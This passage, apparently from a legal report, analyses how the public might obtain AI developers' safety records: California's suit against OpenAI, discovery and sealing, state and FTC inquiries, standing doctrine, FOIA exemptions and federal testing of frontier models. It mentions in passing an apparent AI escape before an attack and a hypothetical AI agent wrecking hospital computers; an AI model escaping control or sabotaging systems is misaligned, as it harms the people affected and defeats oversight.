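Now that Bonta has sued, he can use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Resisting discovery is also riskier than resisting an investigative subpoena, because a judge is already overseeing the case. If OpenAI defied an order to produce its logs, the judge could fine it or treat a disputed fact as proven, such as that its staff had seen signs of an escape before the attack.

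Most documents that parties exchange in discovery never reach the court's public file. Whether a particular record does depends on what the parties do with it.

| What happens to a record | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI gives it to investigators under a subpoena | The attorney general's staff |
| OpenAI hands it over in discovery | Lawyers and experts on both sides, often under a protective order |
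| A party files it in a dispute about discovery | The judge and the parties; the public-access test in rule 2.550 does not apply |
| A party uses it at trial or to seek a ruling on the claims | The public, unless the judge seals it |
| The parties settle before anyone files it | The people who already have it |

Rule 2.550 of the California Rules of Court presumes that court records are open. Before sealing one, the judge must find all of the following:

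- an overriding interest outweighs the public's right of access;
- that interest supports sealing the record;
- publication would probably harm the interest;
- the order is narrow;
- nothing less restrictive would work.

The parties can't avoid this test by agreeing between themselves to keep a record secret.

If OpenAI gave the state a full list of its 80 or so incidents and Bonta filed it to support a request for judgment, OpenAI would have a good argument for sealing descriptions of security holes that it or others had not yet fixed. It would have a weaker argument for sealing the dates, the number of systems affected, or the time it took to notice each incident. A judge could release the list with the dangerous passages blacked out, and would decide on each redaction, which SB 53 leaves to the developer.

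A settlement could prevent all this. Myrow, who has covered several cases against secretive technology companies, says trials can give the public a real view inside those companies, but only if the parties do not settle first. OpenAI might prefer to pay a penalty and accept new safeguards if that kept its internal messages out of court. Bonta might agree, since he would get improvements sooner and avoid the risk of losing. A settlement with a state usually produces a public agreement or judgment, but that document need not include the evidence. Bonta could insist that OpenAI publish a list of incidents as a condition of settling, but he is not obliged to.

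As of December 2026, there were no public reports of a ruling or a settlement in the case.

### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Fifteen other states had written to OpenAI before California announced its formal investigation. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts sent a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August, asking the company to preserve 11 categories of material. These included records of earlier intrusions, policies for safe testing, and staff complaints about safeguards. The attorneys general warned that a court could punish OpenAI if it failed to keep evidence for a later lawsuit. They also demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against anyone at the company for protected whistleblowing.

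A letter demanding that a company preserve records doesn't let officials read them, but it can protect test results that the company left out of its summaries. SB 53's five-year retention rule does not cover those results. If the company destroys one after receiving the letter, it will struggle to claim in court that it was only clearing out old files.

The 15 states do not include California, New York or Illinois. Alabama, which signed the letter, issued its subpoena less than three weeks later under a state law against deceptive trade practices. Several of the subpoena's requests take much of their wording from the letter. These inquiries are separate from the subpoena that 42 attorneys general sent OpenAI in June, which asked about advertising, personal data and the treatment of children, according to Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*.

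The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, is investigating the whole industry. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed the inquiry, which includes Anthropic and OpenAI. Myrow describes it as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The FTC could compare how developers test their models and record failures. That comparison may matter because Pusateri says California has singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has found.

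The FTC can demand documents, but like California's attorney general, it needs a court order to force a company to hand them over. It must generally keep what it receives confidential. If a company formally asks the FTC to narrow or withdraw a compulsory demand, the agency normally publishes that request, so outsiders may learn what the company is trying to withhold before they learn anything from the records. Myrow warns that FTC investigations can take years.

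## Can a citizen sue over a report that was never published?

An attorney general can demand a developer's records, but a private citizen first has to persuade a court to hear the case. In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general may sue a developer over a missing report. A citizen might still sue the government office that owes a report. Legislators could also pass a stronger disclosure law that lets private persons sue developers. If Congress passed it, most of those suits would go to federal court.

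Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. If a document is confidential, people who have no right to see it usually can't claim that its absence harmed them. State courts set their own standing rules, and California's are much less strict.

### Standing and the right to sue

Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff must show three things:

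- **Injury:** the plaintiff has suffered a concrete and personal harm, or is about to.
- **Causation:** the defendant's conduct caused that harm.
- **Redressability:** a ruling for the plaintiff would probably remedy it.

In *Lujan*, environmental groups wanted federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before funding projects abroad that might threaten endangered species. Two members had visited the habitats of such species in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return some day, but neither had plans to. The Supreme Court held that this hope did not make their injury imminent. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court ruled that Congress could not turn the public's interest in lawful government into a personal injury.

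A plaintiff also needs a cause of action, a legal right to bring the claim. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's practice of giving driving tests only in English, relying on a federal regulation against practices with discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that private parties could not sue to enforce the regulation because Congress had not given them a right to. Judges may not create such a right just because it would serve the law's purpose.

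Judge Karen Henderson stressed the difference between having an injury and having a legal right to sue over it in a statement in the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. OMB* (2025), a case about a public database of government spending. If an AI agent wrecked a hospital's computers, the hospital would have an injury but could not sue under SB 53 over the developer's missing incident report. The groups in *Lujan* had a right to sue but could not show an injury. If California amended SB 53 to let any citizen sue, plaintiffs in federal court would still have to prove an injury.

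### When missing information counts as an injury

*United States v. Richardson* (1974) seemed to rule out most suits over secret government reports. William Richardson, a taxpayer, wanted to know how the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) spent its money. The Constitution requires the government to publish a regular account of public spending, but a 1949 law let the CIA keep its accounts secret. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Richardson lacked standing to sue because he had the same complaint as every other taxpayer. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that this might leave nobody able to sue. In that case, he wrote, the matter belonged to Congress and ultimately to the voters.

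Fifteen years later, in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Court took a different view of information that a statute opens to the public. Two advocacy groups sought the records of an American Bar Association committee that advised the government on potential judges, relying on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which gives the public access to such committees' records. The Court held that being refused the records was enough of an injury to give the groups standing. They still lost, because the Court decided that the act did not cover this committee.

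*Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) is a closer precedent for a missing AI safety report, because the information belonged to a private organisation. Voters complained to the commission that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, should register as a political committee and disclose its donors and spending. When the commission dismissed the voters' complaint, they sued it under a provision that let "any party aggrieved" challenge a dismissal.

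The Court held, six to three, that the voters had standing. They wanted the information to help them judge candidates, and lacking it was a concrete harm even though millions of other voters lacked it too. Henderson writes that later precedent has confined *Richardson* to suits that rest on the plaintiff's status as a taxpayer. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in his *Akins* dissent that the majority had turned *Richardson* into "a curio". But a citizen who only wants the government to obey the law still has no standing.

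### A remedy that helps the plaintiff

*Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) shows how a company can defeat a citizen suit by filing its overdue reports before the suit begins. A federal law requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals they store and release. It lets citizens sue those that don't, but only after giving 60 days' notice. A Chicago steel company had filed none of these reports since 1988. When an environmental group sent its notice in 1995, the company filed all the overdue forms, and the group sued anyway.

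The Supreme Court did not decide whether the years without information had injured the group's members. It dismissed the case because nothing the group asked for would make up for those years:

- A declaration that the company had broken the law would be of no use, since the company didn't deny filing late.
- Any penalties would go to the US Treasury.
- An order letting the group inspect the company's records might prevent future breaches, but the group had not alleged that any were likely.
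- Repaying the group's legal costs could not count, because otherwise anybody could gain standing by filing a lawsuit.

A company that keeps breaking the law is easier to sue. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Court let people who used a South Carolina river seek penalties for pollution that was continuing when they sued. The money would again go to the Treasury, but the threat of paying it would discourage the company from polluting further.

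### Why a breach alone is not enough

Since *Akins*, the Court has rejected the idea that any breach of a disclosure law is an injury. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a people-search website had wrongly described Thomas Robins as wealthy, married and a father. He sued under a law that requires credit-reporting companies to follow procedures for accuracy. The Court held that breaking a required procedure does not by itself injure anyone, and gave the example of a company that publishes a wrong postcode. It sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether the errors had caused Robins a concrete harm.

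*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied this to 8,185 people whom a credit agency had labelled as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The agency had sent the false labels for 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court held that only those 1,853 people could sue over the labels, because the other 6,332 files had never left the agency.

The whole group also complained that TransUnion had mailed them legally required information in the wrong format. The Court rejected this claim for everyone except Sergio Ramirez, who had brought the case, because there was no evidence that anyone else had even opened the letters. The Court distinguished *Akins* as a case about a law that entitles the whole public to information, but wrote that a plaintiff must suffer "downstream consequences" from not receiving what the law requires.

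It is still unclear how much use a plaintiff must have for the information. The Court agreed to consider a version of this question in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), which involved the disability-access tester whose 600 hotel lawsuits Goldberg and Hansen criticise. She dropped her claims, and the Court ended the case without answering the question.

### The D.C. Circuit's test

The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, has combined these decisions into a test for "informational injury", the harm of not receiving information that a law entitles one to. As Judge Judith Rogers (2016), in *Friends of Animals v. Jewell*, put it, a plaintiff must show both of the following:

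- **Entitlement:** the government or a third party has withheld information that a statute, as the plaintiff reads it, requires it to disclose to the plaintiff.
- **Harm:** being denied the information causes the type of harm that Congress wanted to prevent by requiring disclosure.

Because the test covers third parties, it could apply to a private AI developer. A plaintiff can also get into court without first winning the argument over what the statute means.

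Friends of Animals, an animal-protection group, failed the entitlement part. It had asked the government to list two species of tortoise as threatened or endangered, and the government missed a 12-month deadline for deciding. Friends of Animals argued that the delay was depriving it of information that the law required officials to publish once they had decided. Rogers held that it had sued too early, because officials owed nobody that information until then.

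The same group had succeeded on this point six weeks earlier in a case about three species of antelope. Endangered Species Law and Policy's *D.C. Circuit Holds Injury Exists Where Statutory Enactment Denies Plaintiffs Right* reports that the court accepted the group's informational injury but rejected its claim. According to Rogers, the cases differed because the group had relied in the antelope case on a provision that itself required disclosure.

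A plaintiff could easily run into the tortoise problem with an AI law. If a federal law copied SB 53's duty to summarise risk assessments, which sets no minimum number of assessments, a plaintiff would have no summary to demand from a developer that had made none.

### Two defeats for a privacy group

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, lost twice in two years on the harm part of the test. Both cases concerned section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002, which requires federal agencies, before collecting personal information electronically, to assess the effect on privacy and publish the assessment "if practicable".

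In 2017, a presidential commission on election integrity asked the states for voter records without first making a privacy impact assessment, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Kollar-Kotelly (2017) found that EPIC had standing to sue over the missing information. But she refused to order an assessment because she did not think the commission was an "agency" that the court could order to produce one.

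The D.C. Circuit agreed that EPIC should lose but disagreed about standing. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity*, it held that section 208 exists to protect individuals' privacy, in this case that of voters. EPIC was not a voter, and it wanted the assessment to inform the public, which was not the interest Congress meant to protect.

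EPIC had also asked the court to stop the commission from collecting voter data. The judges pointed out that this would make EPIC even less likely to get an assessment, because an agency doesn't have to produce one if it isn't collecting data. Someone suing for an AI developer's report could make the same mistake. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. Under a similar federal law, a court order blocking the release would also remove the duty to publish.

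EPIC then changed its bylaws to create formal members and sued on their behalf over the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. It lost again in 2019, in a ruling reprinted in its *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The D.C. Circuit held that section 208, unlike the Freedom of Information Act, was not meant to give the public a general right to information. EPIC's members therefore had to show a threat to their own privacy. They couldn't, because other laws kept census answers confidential and the court would not assume that officials would break those laws.

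In its *Petition for Panel Rehearing* (2019), EPIC argued that this ruling conflicted with *Akins*, *Public Citizen* and *Spokeo*. The argument has some force, since section 208 directs agencies to publish the assessments. But the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case, and in April 2020 the Supreme Court declined without comment to take it (Mealey's, 2020).

These rulings make the stated purpose of an AI disclosure law important. If Congress required developers to publish safety reports and named preventing catastrophes as the law's only purpose, a court might hold that a reader denied a report has not suffered the harm the law was meant to prevent. The reader would then have to show a threat to their own safety, which would be very difficult. Congress could reduce this risk by stating in the law that the public is entitled to the reports so that it can judge the dangers for itself.

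### Relying on information before it disappears

The spending-database case had stronger plaintiffs. Since 2022, Congress has required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to publish, within two business days of approval, its decisions on how agencies may spend their money. OMB took the database offline in March 2025, saying the disclosure rules made its work harder. Two nonprofits, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington and the Protect Democracy Project, sued to restore it.

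The two nonprofits won in the trial court, and in August 2025 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the order during the appeal. Judge Henderson, joined by one other judge, thought both were likely to show an informational injury. They used the data to track spending and warn the public of possible violations, the kind of oversight Congress had wanted to enable. Protect Democracy had also spent time and money on a website that needed the data. That financial loss was enough for standing, so Henderson did not have to decide whether the nonprofits' more abstract interest in the information would have been enough.

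The timing of the spending mattered. In 2017, the D.C. Circuit had dismissed EPIC's spending on finding information elsewhere as a "self-inflicted budgetary choice", but Protect Democracy had built its website before OMB stopped publishing. So a group that already runs a public tracker of AI safety reports would have a better case than one that starts looking into a developer after a report fails to appear.

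Henderson's statement dealt only with whether to suspend the order. The nonprofits were still defending their standing in an April filing, Public Citizen's *Appellees Brief* (2026), so the ruling is useful but not final.

When the database came back online, several dozen documents also referred to spending plans that OMB had not published. According to Law & Crime's *Judge dings Trump admin for violating court order*, Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered OMB to publish the plans it had made part of its decisions through legally binding footnotes. OMB argued that the nonprofits should have complained earlier, but Sullivan answered that they could not have known anything was missing until they saw the restored database.

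A plaintiff might try the same argument if an AI developer's safety report relied on an unpublished annex. It would be harder to win, because a passing mention of an internal test doesn't have the legal force of OMB's footnotes. But the plaintiff would at least learn from the mention that the test existed.

### One reporting law in three versions

Suppose Congress required large developers to report their safety evaluation results for every new model, and let anyone sue over a breach. A nonprofit runs a website that compares the reports, and one developer's report is missing.

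If the law requires developers to publish their reports, the nonprofit probably has standing, because it has a right to the missing report and can't complete its comparison without it. The developer caused this harm, and a court could fix it by ordering publication. Someone who had no plans to read the report would have a weaker case after *TransUnion*.

The nonprofit could probably also sue over a redaction it considered illegal, because the court would start by assuming that the nonprofit's reading of the law was correct. The nonprofit would still have to prove later that the law did not permit the redaction.

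**Only a government office may read the report.** Suppose the law requires developers to send their reports to a federal office, which must keep them confidential, and the same developer sends nothing. The nonprofit's website would have the same gap even if the developer had obeyed the law. The nonprofit has no right to the report, so it has no informational injury. It would also have trouble showing causation and redressability, since the breach did not change what it knows and an order to file the report would help only the office.

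Allowing "any person" to sue would not solve this, as *Lujan* shows. The nonprofit might argue that a missing report makes the office's yearly summary incomplete, but the D.C. Circuit has rejected a similar argument. As Rogers recounts, plaintiffs in a 2011 case accused a circus owner of harming its elephants in violation of the Endangered Species Act. They argued that if they won, the owner might apply for a permit, and officials would then have to publish information about the application. The court held that the ban on harming animals did not itself require anyone to disclose anything. The nonprofit's argument is less speculative because officials must publish the summary every year, but the duty to file confidentially would still not be a duty to inform the nonprofit.

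The nonprofit could instead claim that the missing report makes an AI disaster more likely. It would have to show that the disaster was imminent and that the report would help prevent it, and courts seldom accept such a long chain of guesses.

Congress could keep the report secret and still give the public something to enforce. For example, it could require the office to publish the name of the model and the date it received each report. People would have a right to that notice, and if it were missing, they would know that something had gone wrong. Congress could also let private parties sue on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty, as it already does for fraud against the government. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that such plaintiffs have standing because they are suing over the government's injury and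 not their own. Critics challenge these suits as unconstitutional on other grounds.

**The developer publishes late.** In the third version, the law requires publication, but the developer publishes its report three months after releasing the model and before the nonprofit sues. The nonprofit was injured while it waited. But as in *Steel Co.*, an order to publish would no longer help, and penalties for a past breach would go to the Treasury rather than to the nonprofit. The suit could go ahead if the nonprofit filed it before the report was published, or if it could show that the developer was likely to be late again.

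This is a serious weakness in a law on AI models, because a report matters most when people are deciding whether to use a new model. A developer could withhold the report during that period and publish it only when someone threatened to sue. If the law required 60 days' notice before a suit, as the law in *Steel Co.* did, the developer would know how long it could safely wait after receiving notice.

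### Suing an agency that does nothing

If a federal office ignores a missing report, a citizen might want a court to order it to act, but *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) makes that difficult. Death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in its favour. Eight of the nine justices held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An agency has to choose how to use its limited staff and money, and judges are badly placed to make that choice.

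Congress can overcome the presumption by giving an agency clear instructions about when to enforce. In *Akins*, the election law expressly let voters challenge the dismissal of a complaint. But in 2018, a D.C. Circuit panel held that it could not review a dismissal under the same law when the election commission had relied on its enforcement discretion, though other judges on the court have disagreed.

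A court is more willing to order an agency to perform a specific task than to pursue a broad goal. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmentalists argued that the government was not doing enough to keep off-road vehicles from damaging possible wilderness areas in Utah. The law required officials to preserve the land's suitability as wilderness but did not specify how. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because a court can compel only a "discrete" action that the law requires an agency to take.

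Under these two cases, a citizen with standing could ask a federal court to enforce a duty to publish a summary of AI incidents by 1 March each year. But the court would almost certainly refuse to order an agency to "oversee developers effectively" or to sue a particular company.

### California's more generous courts

Article III does not bind state courts, so a state can let people sue even if they were not harmed themselves. California does this in Proposition 65, a disclosure law that voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. If a warning is missing, any person may sue "in the public interest" after giving 60 days' notice, unless a public prosecutor takes up the case.

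California could give its residents a similar right to enforce SB 53, even for confidential filings. A developer based in another state might try to move such a suit to federal court. If the federal court found that the plaintiff lacked standing, it would normally have to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it.

Under existing law, residents can sue a state office that neglects a clear duty. They can ask a court for a writ of mandate, which orders a public body or official to do something the law requires. The duty must be "ministerial", meaning the official has no choice about whether to perform it. Normally, the person asking must also have a direct interest in the result, but California courts make an exception when the case concerns a public right and a public duty.

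The state's Supreme Court applied that exception in *Save the Plastic Bag Coalition v. City of Manhattan Beach* (2011). A group of plastic-bag makers and distributors challenged the city's bag ban, arguing that the city should first have prepared a full report on the ban's environmental effects. The court held that the companies could sue as citizens who wanted the city to do its duty, and also because the ban affected their business. It ruled that the city did not need to prepare the report. The court also warned that nobody is automatically entitled to use the public-interest exception, and that judges may refuse it when more urgent considerations outweigh the public's interest.

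Other states can be stricter. In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. County of Suffolk* (1991), New York's highest court dismissed a very similar challenge by a trade association that wanted a fuller environmental review of a county's ban on some plastic packaging. The association could not show an environmental harm different from any the general public might suffer.

California also allows taxpayer suits against illegal or wasteful public spending. Section 526a of the state's Code of Civil Procedure now refers to local agencies, but courts have long allowed taxpayers to bring similar claims against state officials. A taxpayer suit is a less natural way to get a missing report, because the taxpayer has to connect the failure to publish with illegal or wasteful spending.

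### Could a resident compel the yearly incident report?

If California's Office of Emergency Services never produced the yearly incident report that SB 53 requires, a resident would have a good case for a writ of mandate. The act says the office "shall" produce the report, so the office has no choice. The report goes to the legislature and the governor, but its purpose is to inform the state's decisions about a public danger, so a court would probably treat the duty as a public one. A resident who won might also recover legal fees, which section 1021.5 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows in cases that significantly benefit the public.

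The office could argue that the resident sued too early. A judge might read the act as making the first report due on 1 January 2027, or sometime that year. The office could also end the case by producing the report, though that would give the resident what they wanted.

A resident would have much less chance of changing what the report contained. The office must leave out trade secrets and other sensitive information. Deciding what to leave out requires judgement, and a court will not normally use a writ of mandate to override an official's judgement unless the official has abused their discretion. The same rule would stop a resident from forcing the attorney general to sue a developer.

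Some omissions would be easier to challenge. The office must review every incident a developer reports, so if it received ten reports and reviewed only six, a court could order it to review the other four. But the incident reports are confidential, so the resident would need to learn from someone inside the office that it had received ten.

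## Can a public-records request reach reports held by government?

A public-records request is one way to find out how many incident reports a state office has received, and it largely avoids the standing problem. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for a record without giving a reason, and may sue if the agency refuses. The Supreme Court noted in *Public Citizen* that the refusal is itself the injury. The outcome usually depends on whether one of the act's nine exemptions covers the record.

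States have similar laws for their own offices. These laws do not give anyone a right to search a private developer's files, so a requester can get only what the developer has given the government or what officials have produced.

### How a federal request works

An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request. If it refuses, the requester must appeal within the agency before suing, but if it misses the deadline, the requester can go straight to court. In court, the agency must justify everything it withholds. Judges start from a strong presumption in favour of disclosure and read the exemptions narrowly, as the court explained in *Jigsaw Productions v. SEC* (2026).

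A requester can't easily challenge the withholding of a document they have never seen, so since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) courts have usually made agencies provide a list, called a Vaughn index, of what they are withholding, with the exemption and the reason for each item. A judge may also read the records in private. The agency must normally release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

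FOIA covers only records that an agency has created or obtained. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes drugs. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the private researchers had kept the data, even though the agency had a right to ask for it. If a developer lets federal testers read evaluation results on its own computers and they take no copy or notes, the agency has no record of the results that anyone could request.

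### Confidential business information

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency has obtained from a person. For decades, when the government had required a company to submit information, courts mainly asked whether releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual shops received from the food-stamp programme.

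The Court held, six to three, that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is necessary. A developer could easily meet this test for evaluation results it has never published, although the agency would need evidence of how the developer treats them. In March 2026, a judge found that the National Cancer Institute had not yet justified using Exemption 4 because its witness had not explained how they knew about a medical journal's confidentiality practices, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026).

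Congress had added a further condition in 2016. An agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. Courts disagree about which interest Exemption 4 protects:

- In 2019, a federal judge in California held that it protects confidentiality itself. Any release destroys confidentiality, so on this reading the 2016 condition adds almost nothing.
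- In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that it protects the company's commercial or financial interests. Several judges in Washington similarly require genuine harm to the company's business.

This disagreement could decide a case about AI. If an evaluation found that a model readily helped users plan cyberattacks, the result might embarrass the developer without giving its rivals anything to copy. An agency could withhold the result under the California reading, but in New York or Washington it would have to explain how releasing it would hurt the developer's business. Older cases did not count bad publicity as competitive harm, but whether it counts now is less clear.

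A company can also sue to prevent a release. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing reports on its hiring of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to, so Chrysler could not rely on Exemption 4 alone. But it could ask a court to overturn a release that broke another law, such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority. Companies still bring these suits, and in 2023 a court let a pipeline company proceed with one over its modelling data, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sunoco Pipeline L.P. v. DOT*.

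### Tesla's crash reports

The dispute over Tesla's crash reports closely parallels a fight over AI safety filings. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. It publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to keep parts confidential. Tesla requested confidentiality for nearly all its descriptions of how crashes happened.

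The Washington Post requested the missing details and sued. Tesla argued that competitors could use them to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. A federal judge in Washington gave a mixed ruling in March 2026, summarised by FOIA Advisor and Mealey's in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

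| Information | Result |
|---|---|
| Tesla's hardware and software versions | NHTSA may withhold it |
| Tesla's descriptions of crashes | NHTSA may withhold them |
| The conditions in which Tesla designed its system to work | NHTSA had not proved that release would cause harm |
| Details reported by other manufacturers | NHTSA had not justified its redactions |
| Crash locations | The judge needed more information about drivers' privacy |

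The judge considered how Tesla treated its own information rather than how the industry treated similar information, so it didn't matter much that other companies published their crash descriptions. NHTSA's habit of granting Tesla's confidentiality requests also helped Tesla, because the company had come to rely on it. An AI regulator that approved confidentiality requests without much scrutiny could weaken the public's case for disclosure years later.

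Tesla drivers could see some of their own cars' data on their phones, but that didn't help the Post either. According to the Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), a judge in another Tesla case six months earlier had accepted that public data can make a release more harmful, because competitors can combine it with the released data.

In May 2026, Tesla published some of its crash descriptions anyway, removing the redactions from all 17 reports of crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Other drivers had caused many of the crashes, but in two cases a remote operator had taken control of the car and driven it into a metal fence or a construction barricade. Because Tesla chose to publish these descriptions, it is hard to believe that releasing them would ever have harmed its business.

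The wider dispute continued in June, when senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it still let Tesla redact details of crashes involving its driver-assistance system. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), points out that the agency's chief counsel reviews confidentiality claims and appears to have the power to reject them.

An earlier lawsuit against NHTSA shows why the underlying data matter. After a fatal crash in 2016, the agency reported that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40% once the company added Autosteer, a steering feature. A sceptical researcher asked for the data and successfully sued when NHTSA refused (Salon, 2019). His firm, Quality Control Systems Corp., published its analysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). It found that only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars in the study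 had complete mileage records from before and after the change, and that the crash rate among those cars had risen by 59%.

That subset was too small and unrepresentative to prove that Autosteer was dangerous, but it undermined the agency's claim. The same doubt applies to the summaries developers publish under SB 53.

### The federal compute reports

Exemption 3 gives agencies a stronger reason to refuse. It applies when another federal statute forbids disclosure or sets out what an agency may withhold, and agencies do not have to meet the 2016 harm condition to use it. In April 2026, a judge let the Commerce Department use it to withhold proposals to add foreign companies to an export-restrictions list. According to FOIA Advisor, the judge also held that the department did not have to separate out the harmless parts.

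This exemption would probably have covered the reports on AI training and computing power that the federal government briefly required. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to collect them under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. His order set separate thresholds for models and for computing clusters:

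- **Models:** more than 10^26 operations of training compute, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report their training activities, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.
- **Clusters:** machines in one data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Companies had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

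The cluster threshold was a speed, unlike the threshold for models. A cluster running at exactly that speed would reach the main model threshold in less than two weeks:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs use perhaps a third to a half of a cluster's theoretical maximum, so about a month is more realistic. Officials with both kinds of report could have checked whether a developer's stated training compute was plausible for its machines.

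In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to report any covered activity during the quarter or planned for the next six months, and answer the bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days. The proposal also raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule.

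Outsiders would have had little chance of reading these reports. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose information that a company submits with a request for confidentiality, unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. A court would probably accept that clause as a ground for withholding the reports under Exemption 3. The clause would also protect anything companies submitted before Trump revoked the order, because the revocation did not change the statute.

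No compulsory federal reporting scheme for frontier AI has publicly replaced Biden's order. Federal testing of frontier models now depends on voluntary arrangements.

### Tests by the US government

The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to its NIST page. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with its predecessor in August 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, by which time the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. There are no public reports of a lawsuit seeking the results or the full agreements.

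Someone who requested the centre's results could argue that Exemption 4 does not protect them, because it covers only information that an agency "obtained from a person". This argument would not work for a developer's own tests. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), the appeals court in New York refused to apply the exemption to the Federal Reserve's records of its own emergency loans, because the central bank had generated that information itself. A test score produced by federal staff is also the government's own work. The centre could reply that the score reveals something about a secret product that the developer supplied, or it could rely on a different exemption.

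Protect Democracy, one of the two nonprofits in the spending-database case, has tried to obtain the rules of another voluntary programme, the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release. It sent requests to four federal bodies on 7 August 2026, according to its court declaration (Protect Democracy, 2026). *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) reports that the group sued them on 1 September over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime". A White House spokesperson replied that the government would not broadcast information to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework*. That isn't a legal ground for refusing a request, so the government still needs an exemption.

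In September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse, the documents naming the framework's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both schemes. On 30 October, the government answered that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. The accompanying Vaughn index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government is withholding under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.

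Exemption 1 covers classified records. Exemption 5 protects material such as legal advice and internal deliberations. It looks doubtful for a finished framework, because agencies generally can't use it to hide rules they have adopted and apply. But the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage. A judge could still reject the position the government takes in the letter. The lawsuit has at least forced the government to disclose the framework's title, date and length.

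AI records do not get special protection because they concern AI. In October 2026, a judge partly rejected the Internal Revenue Service's attempt to withhold "data cards" about its own AI models, according to the Justice Department's *Court Decisions Overview*. The agency had argued that releasing them would reveal law-enforcement techniques.

### The British public-interest test

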